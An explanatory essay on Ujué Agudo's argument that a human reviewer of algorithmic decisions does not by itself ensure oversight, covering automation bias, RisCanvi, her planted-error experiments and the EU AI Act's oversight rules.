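# Ujué Agudo's argument that a human in the loop is no guarantee of oversight

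## What Agudo argues, and the ideas it rests on

Ujué Agudo is a researcher in Pamplona, Spain, who studies how algorithms affect their users' judgement. Governments and companies that automate decisions often have a person check the software's result before anyone acts on it. Agudo and several co-authors argue that this arrangement does not by itself give the person control, because the software's result changes how the person sees the case.

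A prison official who has to judge how likely an inmate is to reoffend might open the file and find that software has already rated the inmate high risk. Below the rating are two buttons, "confirm" and "modify". On paper the official makes the decision, but they never have to give their own view of the inmate and can close the case with one click. If the rating is wrong, human review corrects it only if the official notices the error and is willing to press "modify". Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe a screen like this in RisCanvi, a system for assessing inmates in Catalonia, and modelled their experiments on it.

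The official in this example is a "human in the loop," a person who must confirm, change or reject an automated system's output before it takes effect. "Human oversight" is the legal and practical task of watching an AI system and stepping in when it makes a mistake. Agudo argues that an institution can have a human in the loop and still lack human oversight.

The software in the example is a decision support system, which assesses a case or recommends a decision before a person decides. A quasi-automated system in effect decides by itself, and the person involved rarely intervenes or adds almost nothing. If an official confirms every rating without reading the file, the support system has become quasi-automated, even if the rules still leave the decision to the official.

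Agudo's argument also draws on two concepts from psychology, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by David Lyell and co-authors in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for the patient. Anchoring is the tendency for the first piece of information someone receives, whether from a person or a computer, to pull their later judgement towards it. The 2024 paper connects the two ideas: if an official reads "high risk" first, they may only adjust from that rating, so a wrong rating will tend to go uncorrected.

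### From persuasion to review

Agudo works at Bikolabs, part of the digital-product studio Biko. Agudo also works with Helena Matute, a psychologist at the University of Deusto in Bilbao who supervised Agudo's doctorate. Biko's chief executive, Diego Cenzano, writes in the prologue to Agudo's 2024 book that its authors spent years designing digital products that rely on persuasion.

The conference papers that the Universidad de Deusto lists for Agudo and Matute show that their interests shifted. In May and November 2021, they spoke about how algorithms influence political and dating decisions. By December 2023, their topic was a biased decision support system with a human in the loop, and in Prague in July 2024, their topic was the order in which people receive wrong AI support.

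Agudo's early research examined whether an algorithm could change people's preferences. For *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) ran four online experiments that each began with a fake personality test. Every participant received the same vague report, presented as personal, so that they would take the algorithm seriously. The report was fairly convincing, as participants in the first experiment rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then looked at photographs of eight fictitious candidates, for political office or for a date, and rated how willing they would be to vote for or message each one.

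The experimenters tried to influence these ratings in two ways. In the explicit version, four of the eight photographs carried a badge claiming "+90% compatibility" with the participant. In the covert version, the experimenters instead showed participants four of the faces several times beforehand, because people tend to like what looks familiar.

In the first experiment, with 441 people, those who saw badges on political candidates preferred the badged candidates by about half a standard deviation, while those who saw no badges had no preference. In the second, with 218 people, familiarity alone did not significantly shift votes. The third tested dating choices with 280 people. Participants favored familiar faces, but the badge's effect was not statistically significant. A fourth experiment, with 400 people, tested both methods in both settings and produced the same pattern.

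The contrast between voting and dating is weaker than it sounds. In the third experiment, the badge and the repeated exposure had standardised effects of the same size, 0.24, but only one was statistically significant. In the fourth, all four effects were in the same direction but differed in size. There is firmer evidence that people who knew only a candidate's face moved towards the choice of an algorithm that had no information about them.

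The participants' situation still differed from the prison official's. They had no manifesto or dating profile to read, saw most of the photographs for a second or two, and had nothing at stake. Agudo and Matute infer that the more sophisticated algorithms of everyday life can surely exert a much stronger influence, which is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. The participants also had no evidence that contradicted the algorithm, whereas an official has such evidence in the file. Agudo, Karlos G. Liberal, Miren Arrese and Matute examined that harder case in their 2024 experiments.

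### The paternalistic algorithm

Agudo Díaz and Liberal (2024) set out the wider theory in *El algoritmo paternalista*, a Spanish-language book that the Pamplona publisher Katakrak brought out in November 2024 (Agudo signs it with both surnames). They ask why people hand so many decisions to software, and answer that two beliefs with separate histories have come together.

One idea is faith in automation. The book traces it from nineteenth-century utopians, who imagined machines doing all the work, to what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls technological solutionism, the habit of treating political and moral problems as technical ones. The other is the belief that people decide badly. Behavioural economists have documented many ways they do so, such as procrastinating, misjudging risks and acting on impulse. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein used these findings to argue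 for "libertarian paternalism", a political programme in which governments and firms steer people towards better choices with small interventions, or nudges, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. One example is a pension plan in which employees agree in advance to raise their savings rate with every pay rise, unless they cancel.

Together, the two beliefs make handing a decision to a machine look like a favour to the person who would otherwise have made it. Agudo Díaz and Liberal use the term "paternalistic algorithm" for the resulting technology, which anticipates people's decisions, automates them and so reduces people's autonomy. They think it goes further than the nudge, because Thaler and Sunstein at least promised to respect freedom of choice, whereas an algorithm often narrows the options before the person knows there is a choice to make.

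The authors' argument does not depend on either belief being true. They report the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that a notorious Facebook experiment in "emotional contagion" changed the share of positive or negative words in users' posts by barely 0.1%, and they reply that once a society accepts the story, its truth hardly matters. That may explain why institutions buy such systems, but it does not show that a risk score sways the official who reads it. If algorithms had only trivial effects on judgement, the case against relying on a human in the loop would be much weaker, so the claim that they influence officials has to rest on experiments.

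The book describes several ways in which people lose autonomy to these systems, ranging roughly from mild to severe. In the mildest, software filters the options a person sees. Netflix, for example, has more than 5,000 titles, but its software chooses a small selection to show each user on the home page, and the user picks freely from that selection.

Defaults go further, since the software's choice takes effect unless someone stops it. Google Maps may change a route mid-journey, and a driver who wants to keep the old one has to find and press the right button while driving. Bikolabs built a working prototype called Sebastian to show that designers could do otherwise. It cuts the power to a Google Home speaker on a spoken command, so the household decides when the speaker stops listening.

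"Conditioned support" comes next. The best-known example given is COMPAS, a privately owned system that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and whose owner does not let outsiders inspect how it works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared past COMPAS scores with what defendants went on to do, and found that just over 65% of the predictions were right. Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old whom police had arrested for taking a bicycle and a scooter, scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robberies on his record, scored 3. Prater committed another offence within about two years, and Borden did not.

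These figures concern the score and do not show how often judges followed a bad one. A defender of the system could say that the judge is there to catch such errors. The book replies that in most support systems, people never state a judgement of their own; they confirm or modify the machine's.

In quasi-automated decisions, the human contributes even less. At many airports, electronic gates compare a traveller's face with the passport, and border guards step in only when the equipment fails or flags an anomaly. Agudo Díaz and Liberal connect this to a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the ironies of automation. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the same operator in charge of whatever the machine cannot handle. They also expect the operator to take over in an emergency after watching passively. In a self-driving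 car, for example, a driver at rest needs 10 to 20 seconds to regain even minimal control. The office equivalent is rubber-stamping, where the institution wants the operator's approval but has no real use for their analysis.

### The argument step by step

The case against treating a reviewer as a guarantee draws on both the book and the 2024 paper. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Oversight needs a reviewer who can notice errors and disagree. Agudo and colleagues list what this takes: skill, experience, motivation and time, some understanding of how the system works, and the ability to go against it.
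2. The usual procedure shows the machine's answer first. In this AI-first order the reviewer sees the AI's assessment before stating a judgement. In the opposite, judgement-first order, the reviewer commits to a view and only then sees the AI's.
3. The machine's answer alters the reviewer's judgement. It can act as an anchor, and automation bias can carry a wrong answer through to the final decision.
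4. Reviewers often lack the time, knowledge, authority or incentive to object. Many systems are too opaque to question, and the person may get the blame for a bad outcome after overriding the machine as well as after leaving it alone.
5. So the presence of a reviewer does not establish control. Agudo Díaz and Liberal add that it can create a false sense of security.

The conclusion is modest. Reviewers may catch errors, but an institution can't assume they will just because it has assigned them to review decisions. Anyone who wants to rely on the reviewer therefore has to show that the review works, which most rules on automated decisions have not required.

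The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is also the one that evidence could overturn. Agudo and colleagues concede that the effect is less consistent in studies of risk assessment in the justice system than in studies of aviation or medicine, and that in some of the justice studies people mostly stuck to their own predictions. In their own two experiments, wrong AI support made people's verdicts less accurate, particularly when the support came first.

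The problem in premise 4 would remain even if premise 3 were false. An official may see at once that a rating is wrong but lack the time to challenge it because forty files are due by evening. An official with plenty of time and full authority may still read a file differently after seeing "high risk" at the top. Extra staff would help the overworked official but might not stop the rating from influencing the other. How often reviewers lack time or authority will vary from office to office, and cannot be worked out from a list of what good review requires.

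Premise 2 describes a habit of design. An institution could change it, and Agudo's proposals for better review start there.

This argument is somewhat at odds with the book. The book attacks the idea that people are too irrational to be left to decide, yet premise 3 relies on research into cognitive bias, the same tradition that supplied the idea. A supporter of automation could accept all the findings on anchoring and conclude that the human should be removed. The best reply available to Agudo is that anchoring depends on what people see and when they see it, which the designer of the screen decides. A poor result when people see the AI's output first may therefore be due as much to the procedure as to the person.

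Agudo Díaz and Liberal do not want the person removed. They class total automation as the most extreme form of the paternalistic algorithm, because it assumes that the software decides better alone. Their example is Facebook's advertising system. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the system let advertisers hide job and housing adverts from users according to "ethnic affinity", and the company removed the option only after two and a half years and several legal cases. Agudo Díaz and Liberal think arguing about AI in all-or-nothing terms is a mistake, and they welcome it for work that is dirty, dull or dangerous. They distinguish this from using AI to estimate whether a defendant is guilty or will reoffend, or how much protection a victim of gender violence needs, and they want a public debate about each such use before an authority adopts it.

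## How a wrong AI assessment changes a reviewer's judgement

Agudo's argument needs evidence that a machine's answer changes the judgement of the person reviewing it. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison algorithm that the 2024 experiments imitate, seems a good place to look, because its users rarely overrule it. Prison staff had contradicted it in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009, according to a count by *La Vanguardia* repeated in *Telos*, a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica. Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reports that Jordi Camps, head of rehabilitation services in the Catalan prison administration, said professionals changed the result in 1% of cases.

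Agudo and colleagues cite the 3.2% alongside the finding that only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi had rated high risk went on to reoffend. These two figures can't establish that officials approve ratings that are mostly wrong, although the comparison suggests it and it may be true.

### What RisCanvi's agreement rate can show

*Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit for the Catalan government, shows that the calculation behind a rating is simple. Staff fill in a short questionnaire with ten risk factors, and the software adds up points. For violence inside prison, a history of violence counts 3 points and a lack of money 2, while being a convicted prisoner rather than one awaiting trial takes off 3. An inmate to whom all three apply scores 2, below the cut-off of 5, and is rated low risk. A high score leads to a longer questionnaire with 43 factors and a possible result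 of low, medium or high. The software rates five risks separately, including self-harm, breaking the terms of a sentence and violent reoffending.

Most of these ratings are low, and low ratings are usually right. In older data reported by El Periódico (2021), 4.6% of people with a low rating reoffended. An official who confirms each low rating will therefore agree with the software nearly all the time, and will usually be right. The 18% covers only high ratings, unlike the 3.2%, which covers all of them.

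The audit's newer error rates allow a rough calculation for violent reoffending. Suppose staff assess 1,000 inmates with the long questionnaire and 70 later commit a violent offence, about the share in the auditors' data. RisCanvi would rate 19 of those 70 as high risk, along with 92 of the other 930. About 17% of the inmates rated high risk would therefore commit a violent offence, close to the older figure, compared with about 6% of the 889 rated low or medium. For reoffending of any kind, the same calculation shows that more than half of those rated high risk would reoffend, because many more people commit some new offence than a violent one.

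A "high risk" rating is a poor forecast of what one person will do, but people with that rating reoffend violently about three times as often as the rest. An official who confirms the rating of someone who later does not reoffend has not necessarily made a mistake. To do better, the official would have to know which of the 111 high ratings to reject. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University who has studied the tool, told Pascual that people who work from the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm.

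Officials may also agree with the rating because it is partly their own work, since they enter many of the judgements the software uses to calculate it. Disagreeing takes effort too because, as Agudo and colleagues note, a different person has to validate any change to a rating. An official with doubts may decide that a change isn't worth the effort, which is a failure of oversight but has little to do with anchoring.

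None of this clears the officials. They probably do not know the 18% figure, because the system does not display it. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, found that RisCanvi was fairly good at recognising people with a low risk of violent reoffending and much worse at recognising those with a high risk. Prosecutors nonetheless tend to give medium and high ratings great weight. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, says judges defer almost completely to the algorithm, but bases this on legal scholarship, audits and official documents rather than on a count of decisions. The error rates from Dribia Data Research do not settle the matter either, because they cover only the algorithm's output and not what staff do with it.

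To tell deference from justified agreement, a researcher has to know which assessments are wrong and check whether reviewers correct them. Nobody can know on the day of a prisoner's assessment whether it is wrong. Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and Matute knew which assessments were wrong in their experiments because they introduced the errors themselves.

### One planted error in three cases

For the first experiment, Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 people in Spain through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person judged three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of threats and one of trespassing. The researchers told participants that an artificial intelligence system would support them, but no such system existed, and the researchers had set its answers in advance.

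In every case the participant first read a description of the crime and seven witness testimonies. All seven pointed to the same verdict, either innocence or guilt, though two were somewhat ambiguous. Other people had already rated how strongly each testimony suggested guilt, so the researchers could say which verdict was right. The fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as "high" or "low". It agreed with the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants did not know the AI's error rate, and officials who use such systems usually don't either.

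After reading the testimonies, each participant did two tasks in a randomly assigned order. In one, they saw the AI's assessment and pressed "confirm" or "modify", as on the RisCanvi screen, and those who pressed "modify" chose high, medium or low. In the other, they gave their own judgement on the same three-point scale, without the AI's assessment on screen. Seventy-six people saw the AI's assessment first, and 74 gave their own judgement first.

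On the case with the planted error, 66.2% of the judgement-first group got the verdict right when they judged by themselves, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group, who had already seen the wrong assessment. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, and both groups answered the same question from the same kind of evidence, so the wrong assessment is by far the most likely cause of the gap.

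Yet few people simply took over the error. At the confirm-or-modify step, 25 of the 150, or 16.7%, ended with the same verdict as the AI. Accuracy at that step was poor all the same, at 43.2% in the judgement-first group and 34.2% in the AI-first group, a difference small enough to be chance. Only three answers were possible, so everyone who was neither right nor compliant must have settled on "medium":

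| Final answer at the confirm-or-modify step, planted error | AI-first (76 people) | Judgement-first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 26 | 32 |
| "Medium" | 35 | 32 |
| The AI's wrong verdict | 15 | 10 |

Across the two groups, "medium" was the most common answer. In the judgement-first group, 49 people were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct verdict. Judging first protected the initial judgement, but much of the advantage was gone by the final verdict.

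Seeing the AI's assessment first also helped reviewers when it was right. In the two cases without an error, 63.2% of the AI-first group gave the right verdict both times in their own judgements, against 35.1% of the judgement-first group. This gain is about as large as the loss on the case the AI got wrong, and the AI was right twice as often as it was wrong, so these results alone don't clearly show that seeing its answer first makes reviewers worse overall.

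### Nine cases and a finer scale

A three-point scale is realistic, since risk tools use one, but it captures only large changes of mind. So in the second experiment participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0, for a low probability of guilt, to 100. Agudo and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico or Spain. Each person judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three, one for each type of crime. It was never wrong in the first case, so that participants would gain some confidence in it.

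The researchers wrote six new cases with GPT-4, edited them, and calibrated the testimonies with help from 52 employees of a technology consultancy. They dropped the ambiguous testimonies and kept five clear ones per case, so that if an AI error misled people, it would be in cases they could easily have solved alone.

These are the average ratings of guilt that participants gave as their own judgement:

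| | Judgement-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, testimonies point to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| AI wrong, testimonies point to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| AI right, testimonies point to innocence | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| AI right, testimonies point to guilt | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Seeing a wrong AI assessment moved the average rating nine or ten points towards the AI's side, or about half a standard deviation. The average participant still leaned towards the correct answer.

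Correct assessments made no significant difference for either verdict, and Agudo and colleagues infer that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem. Their data support this only weakly. Both differences favoured correct support, and a test of the overall pattern was significant (p = 0.022). The cases also left little room for correct advice to help. Someone who already puts guilt at 19 can lower it by at most 19 points when the AI agrees, but can raise it by up to 81 when the AI disagrees. Harder cases, which people often get wrong alone, would be a fairer test of how much correct advice helps.

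At the confirm-or-modify step, participants still chose between high, medium and low. In the AI-first group, 24.2% adopted the AI's wrong verdict on at least one of the three planted errors and 29.5% got all three right. In the judgement-first group, the figures were 21.1% and 31.3%. Neither difference between the groups was significant. The other 61 people in each group, nearly half, never adopted a wrong verdict but answered "medium" at least once.

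The percentages are low partly because they count only people who got all three cases right. A person with a two-in-three chance of being right on each case would get all three right about 30% of the time. The change of scale is a more serious problem. Agudo and colleagues write that wrong support lowered the judgement-first group's accuracy to the other group's level, but the judgement-first participants had given their earlier judgements as numbers from 0 to 100, so there is no comparable earlier figure to measure a fall from. The evidence for that fall comes from the first experiment, which had one wrong case and 74 people.

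### Swayed without obeying

About five in six participants in the first experiment rejected the planted error, and more than three-quarters of those in the second never adopted one, so it would overstate the evidence to say that people obey the algorithm. Yet many of these participants still failed to reach the verdict that the testimonies supported. The wrong assessment made them somewhat less confident in the right answer, even though they didn't accept the AI's answer.

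This makes oversight hard to check from a record of how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's assessment. An auditor who saw that reviewers in the first experiment had rejected the AI's error 83% of the time might conclude that the review was working well. But only 58 of the 150, or 39%, had reached the right verdict. A reviewer could reject the error and still give a defendant with seven testimonies of innocence a "medium" probability of guilt. RisCanvi's 3.2% disagreement rate could mislead an auditor in the opposite direction, because reviewers who usually agree with the algorithm may have good reason to.

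Whether "medium" counts as a failure is debatable. By the third case of the first experiment, participants had seen the AI give the sensible answer twice. It isn't irrational to give some weight to a source with that record, and in real life a second opinion is sometimes based on information that isn't in the file. In the experiments, such caution counts as an error because the testimonies define the right answer. Still, a reviewer whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes has to do more than choose a rating between their own and the machine's. The buttons may have encouraged this kind of compromise. Someone who "modifies" a high rating can lower it one step to medium and feel that they have corrected it. Anchoring would work this way, although the data don't show anyone's reasons.

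Neither experiment included a group that judged every case without AI. The judgement-first group comes close, because its members gave their own verdict on each case before seeing the AI's answer to it, but they had already seen its answers to earlier cases. A group that judged each case twice without AI would have shown how many people change their answer merely because they are asked again. Some of the 17 lost verdicts in the first experiment could have changed for that reason, and the experiment can't rule this out.

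The participants were also mostly lay people. In the first experiment, only 12 reported any work or study related to justice. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, but the participants in these experiments did not face a real defendant or answer to a superior. They also judged past acts, which the researchers thought easier for a novice than predicting future ones. An official who completes the long RisCanvi questionnaire has to interview the inmate and may therefore hold a firmer view.

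Some of the experiments' artificial features probably made the AI's influence look smaller than it would be at work. Agudo and colleagues expected that more ambiguous testimonies would have produced more compliance, and few prison files are as one-sided as five witnesses who all suggest innocence. The fictitious AI also gave its verdict without reasons. Current language models can produce long arguments for an answer, right or wrong, and a reviewer can question them about it. These experiments cannot show whether that would make an error easier or harder to reject.

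### When reviewers resist

Earlier studies differ on how far people defer to software. In the prescribing experiment by David Lyell and co-authors, wrong advice from the software raised errors by more than half. Grgić-Hlača and co-authors found much less deference in 2019. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw a program's prediction and could revise their own. They did so in only a minority of cases.

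Deference may have been low in that experiment because participants stated a view before they saw the program's prediction and knew that the program was right only 68% of the time. But accuracy can drop sharply even when most people hold firm. In the judgement-first group of the 2024 experiment, 17 fewer correct verdicts out of 74 brought accuracy down from 66% to 43%. Studies that count changes of mind and studies that count errors may therefore be describing much the same behaviour.

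People may also defer selectively. In another 2019 experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite, Green and Chen found that participants went along with the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for Black defendants and low risk for white ones. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a specialist in the ethics of algorithms, similarly told Pascual that some officials hide behind the algorithm when it suits them and reject it when it clashes with their prejudices. An average rate of agreement would not show this pattern, because the same prejudice leads a reviewer to overrule the algorithm in some cases and follow it in others.

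The best evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong score comes from a real workplace. Gupta (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarises a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of call workers who decide which child-welfare referrals need a closer look. The software had miscalculated some of its inputs, so the workers sometimes saw a wrong risk score. Their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one on the screen. When the displayed score was too low, they used their experience and other information to take up cases they would have passed over if they had followed it.

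That result counts against the claim that a wrong assessment always misleads the reviewer. The wrong scores may still have had an effect, since the workers might have tracked the true risk even better without them. Unlike many reviewers, these workers could also open the underlying records, knew how to read them, and had extensive training in screening referrals. Gupta contrasts them with the pilots of an Air France flight who made poor decisions when the autopilot disengaged, because they had never trained without it. Officials who learn their job using risk scores may be more like those pilots.

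## What EU law asks of the human reviewer, and Agudo's objections

Lawmakers can require some of what helped those child-welfare workers resist wrong scores, such as training and the authority to disagree with the software. The European Union does so in its AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024 that places stricter duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and the courts. Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an institution might add an employee who approves every output and argue that the right no longer applies. The AI Act goes further by specifying what the human must be able to do.

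### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the article with amendments up to July 27, 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This requirement includes the system's interface. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Providers can build the oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

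The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of the possibility of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it, through a stop button or a similar procedure.

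All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to decide how much a given system needs.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as using software to match people's faces against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

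The second person makes it harder to accept a match carelessly. In RisCanvi, a second person has to validate an official's change to a rating, so disagreeing with the rating takes extra work. It is better to attach the extra work to accepting a result, as the biometric rule does, but that rule does not cover risk scores. The two reviewers can also start with the same suggested match, which could mislead both of them in the same way.

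The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, for many high-risk uses, tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Neither article limits a reviewer's caseload. An official with forty files due by evening could argue that "support" includes enough time to read them, but the text doesn't settle the point.

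None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

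The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that delays in writing the technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The same amendment softened a separate, general duty on AI literacy. Companies used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

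Agudo's objections concern the idea behind rules like Article 14 and whether people can do what such rules require of them. They can't be based on failures under Article 14 itself, because nobody has yet had to comply with it.

### Three conditions, compared with the Act

Agudo Díaz and Liberal write that the AI Act sets three conditions for human participation in a decision. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and reaches its decisions, and weigh the relevant information independently of it. Agudo Díaz and Liberal think these conditions are hard to meet because many systems are opaque and people struggle to carry out this kind of oversight.

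Their footnote for the list cites Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Green drew the conditions from several policy documents, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The version that lawmakers adopted in 2024 matches them only in part:

| Condition in the book | Nearest wording in the adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can disagree with the algorithm | They can disregard, override or reverse its output (Article 14) and have the necessary authority (Article 26) |
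| Reviewers understand how it works and decides | They understand its "relevant capacities and limitations" and can interpret its output (Article 14) |
| Reviewers weigh the information independently | They "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it too much (Article 14) |

The Act does well at covering the reviewer's power to disagree. It requires less in the way of understanding, since a reviewer could know a system's limitations without being able to follow its calculations. Knowing the limitations may be more useful. RisCanvi's scoring is simple enough for an official to follow, but following it doesn't reveal which high ratings are wrong. An official who knew that the tool is poor at recognising people who will reoffend violently would at least know where to be careful.

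So the book's objection about opacity is weaker against the adopted text than it first appears. A provider could test a system and publish its error rates even if nobody could fully explain how the system works. The objection still applies when the people using a system don't know where it fails. Agudo Díaz and Liberal describe BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for a Spanish government discount on electricity bills. In 2019 the non-profit Civio reported that design errors led BOSCO to reject some widows and large families who were entitled to the discount, and it went to court for access to the source code. An official who didn't know about these errors would have had no particular reason to check those applications.

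The book differs most from the Act on independent judgement. It credits the Act with requiring reviewers to form their own view of the evidence, but the final text of Article 14 does not require this. A reviewer could have every ability the article lists and still read the software's rating first and press "confirm". This safeguard is the one that matters most to Agudo's research, so its absence makes the criticism stronger.

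Agudo Díaz and Liberal also object that discussions of oversight overlook other people whom the output affects, such as judges and prosecutors. Defence lawyers struggle to contest a RisCanvi rating when they don't know how much weight each factor carries. The abilities in Article 14 are for the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". If that means only the prison official, the official may learn the tool's weaknesses while the judge who later reads "high risk" in a report does not. Agudo Díaz and Liberal don't make this argument about the wording of Article 14, but it follows from the problem they describe.

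### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

A defender of the Act can reasonably answer the claim that human presence guarantees nothing by pointing to Article 14, which requires providers to make *effective* oversight possible. Putting a person in front of a screen would not be enough. The article also explicitly mentions automation bias.

The defender could add that the 2024 experiments tested mostly lay people who did not know the AI's error rate, so the results may show what happens without the safeguards in Article 14 and Article 26. Agudo and colleagues can't rule this out, because they did not compare participants who had been warned with those who had not.

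Awareness of automation bias may still not solve the problem. In the experiments, the wrong assessment affected the judgements people gave as their own, as well as the buttons they pressed. A warning about automation bias is most useful to a reviewer who has noticed that the rating conflicts with the file and is tempted to accept it anyway. If the rating has already changed how convincing the testimonies seem, even a reviewer who knows all about automation bias may notice no conflict and sincerely believe that the evidence supports the rating.

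General awareness also doesn't help reviewers know which outputs to distrust. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of every rating may catch more errors but also change more correct ratings. Most RisCanvi ratings are low, and most of those low ratings are right, so suspecting them all could easily make decisions worse.

Green concludes in a review of the research that training does not remove automation bias. Training may still reduce it, which would be worthwhile. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2024 experiments and telling half of the participants how often the AI is wrong and how its answers can sway them. If the warned participants judged the cases with planted errors about as well as people who hadn't seen the AI's answer, the Act's approach would look much sounder.

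The claim that awareness comes too late is an inference from the experiments. Agudo Díaz and Liberal themselves make a broader objection, that nobody yet knows how people and AI should interact to keep an automated system's errors out of the final decision.

Article 14's interface requirements would allow a provider to hide the rating until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, which would be a better answer to automation bias than a warning. But they do not require this, and a regulator who thought of automation bias mainly as a lack of awareness might never ask for it.

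### Who takes the blame

Agudo Díaz and Liberal object that a reviewer in a quasi-automated system may have little real control, yet the institution may still hold that person responsible for an error, whether or not they intervened. They cite Tesla's Autopilot. By their account, US authorities wanted Tesla to change it in May 2024 because it returned control to drivers only seconds before a possible crash. The driver can then be blamed for swerving and hitting something, or for failing to supervise the car if they do nothing.

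Green adds that the algorithm tends to get the credit when things go well. An agency can justify buying software by arguing that it decides better than fallible officials, then point out after a failure that an official had the final say. This benefits both the agency and the vendor, because the official takes the blame and the software keeps its reputation.

The false sense of security that Agudo Díaz and Liberal warn of can also make a weak system easier to adopt. Green argues that officials who believe a human will catch the errors have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as the default answer in US public-sector AI policy and questions the assumption that it preserves accountability.

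This objection is weaker the more control the reviewer had. It would be odd to excuse a trained official who had the records, time and authority to correct a plainly wrong score but didn't check it. The AI Act also gives reviewers some protection, because a deployer who assigns the review to someone without training or authority breaches Article 26. A court or employer could then consider what the organisation did wrong as well as what the reviewer missed.

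Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 for companies and public bodies. The guide interprets the clause on automation bias as a way to make people aware that those who interact with the system bear final responsibility for a prediction or decision, though elsewhere it assigns responsibility to people at both the provider and the deployer. The clause itself concerns what the provider must enable overseers to do. Reading it as a reminder of overseers' responsibility comes close to the shift of blame that Green and the book criticise.

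### Testing reviewers with deliberate errors

A more promising idea in the same guide is AESIA's suggestion that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether the people who will use the system notice them. Deployers would use it for testing before release and for training staff, with cases like those they will meet at work. It should run only in a test environment, because a planted error in the live system could lead to a real mistake.

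One of AESIA's examples is a system that recommends how much aid a family should receive. In forced-error mode, it proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range. In another example, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose, and a doctor has to correct it.

AESIA's procedure is close to what Agudo and colleagues did when they planted errors in their criminal cases. It is stricter than counting rejected outputs, since the participants who settled on "medium" would fail it.

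The test has limits. Staff who know they are in a training exercise will probably look harder for errors than they would in their normal work, after hundreds of correct recommendations. An obvious mismatch between aid and income is also easier to catch than a risk rating that is wrong but believable. The exercise shows whether reviewers corrected the error, but not how much the AI's output influenced their judgement. To measure that, the deployer would need some reviewers to judge the same cases without the AI.

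AESIA doesn't set a pass mark for the test. Its list of suggested technical documents includes manuals that describe the forced-error function, but no report of how reviewers performed. A provider could therefore document the function thoroughly without disclosing how many reviewers missed the errors.

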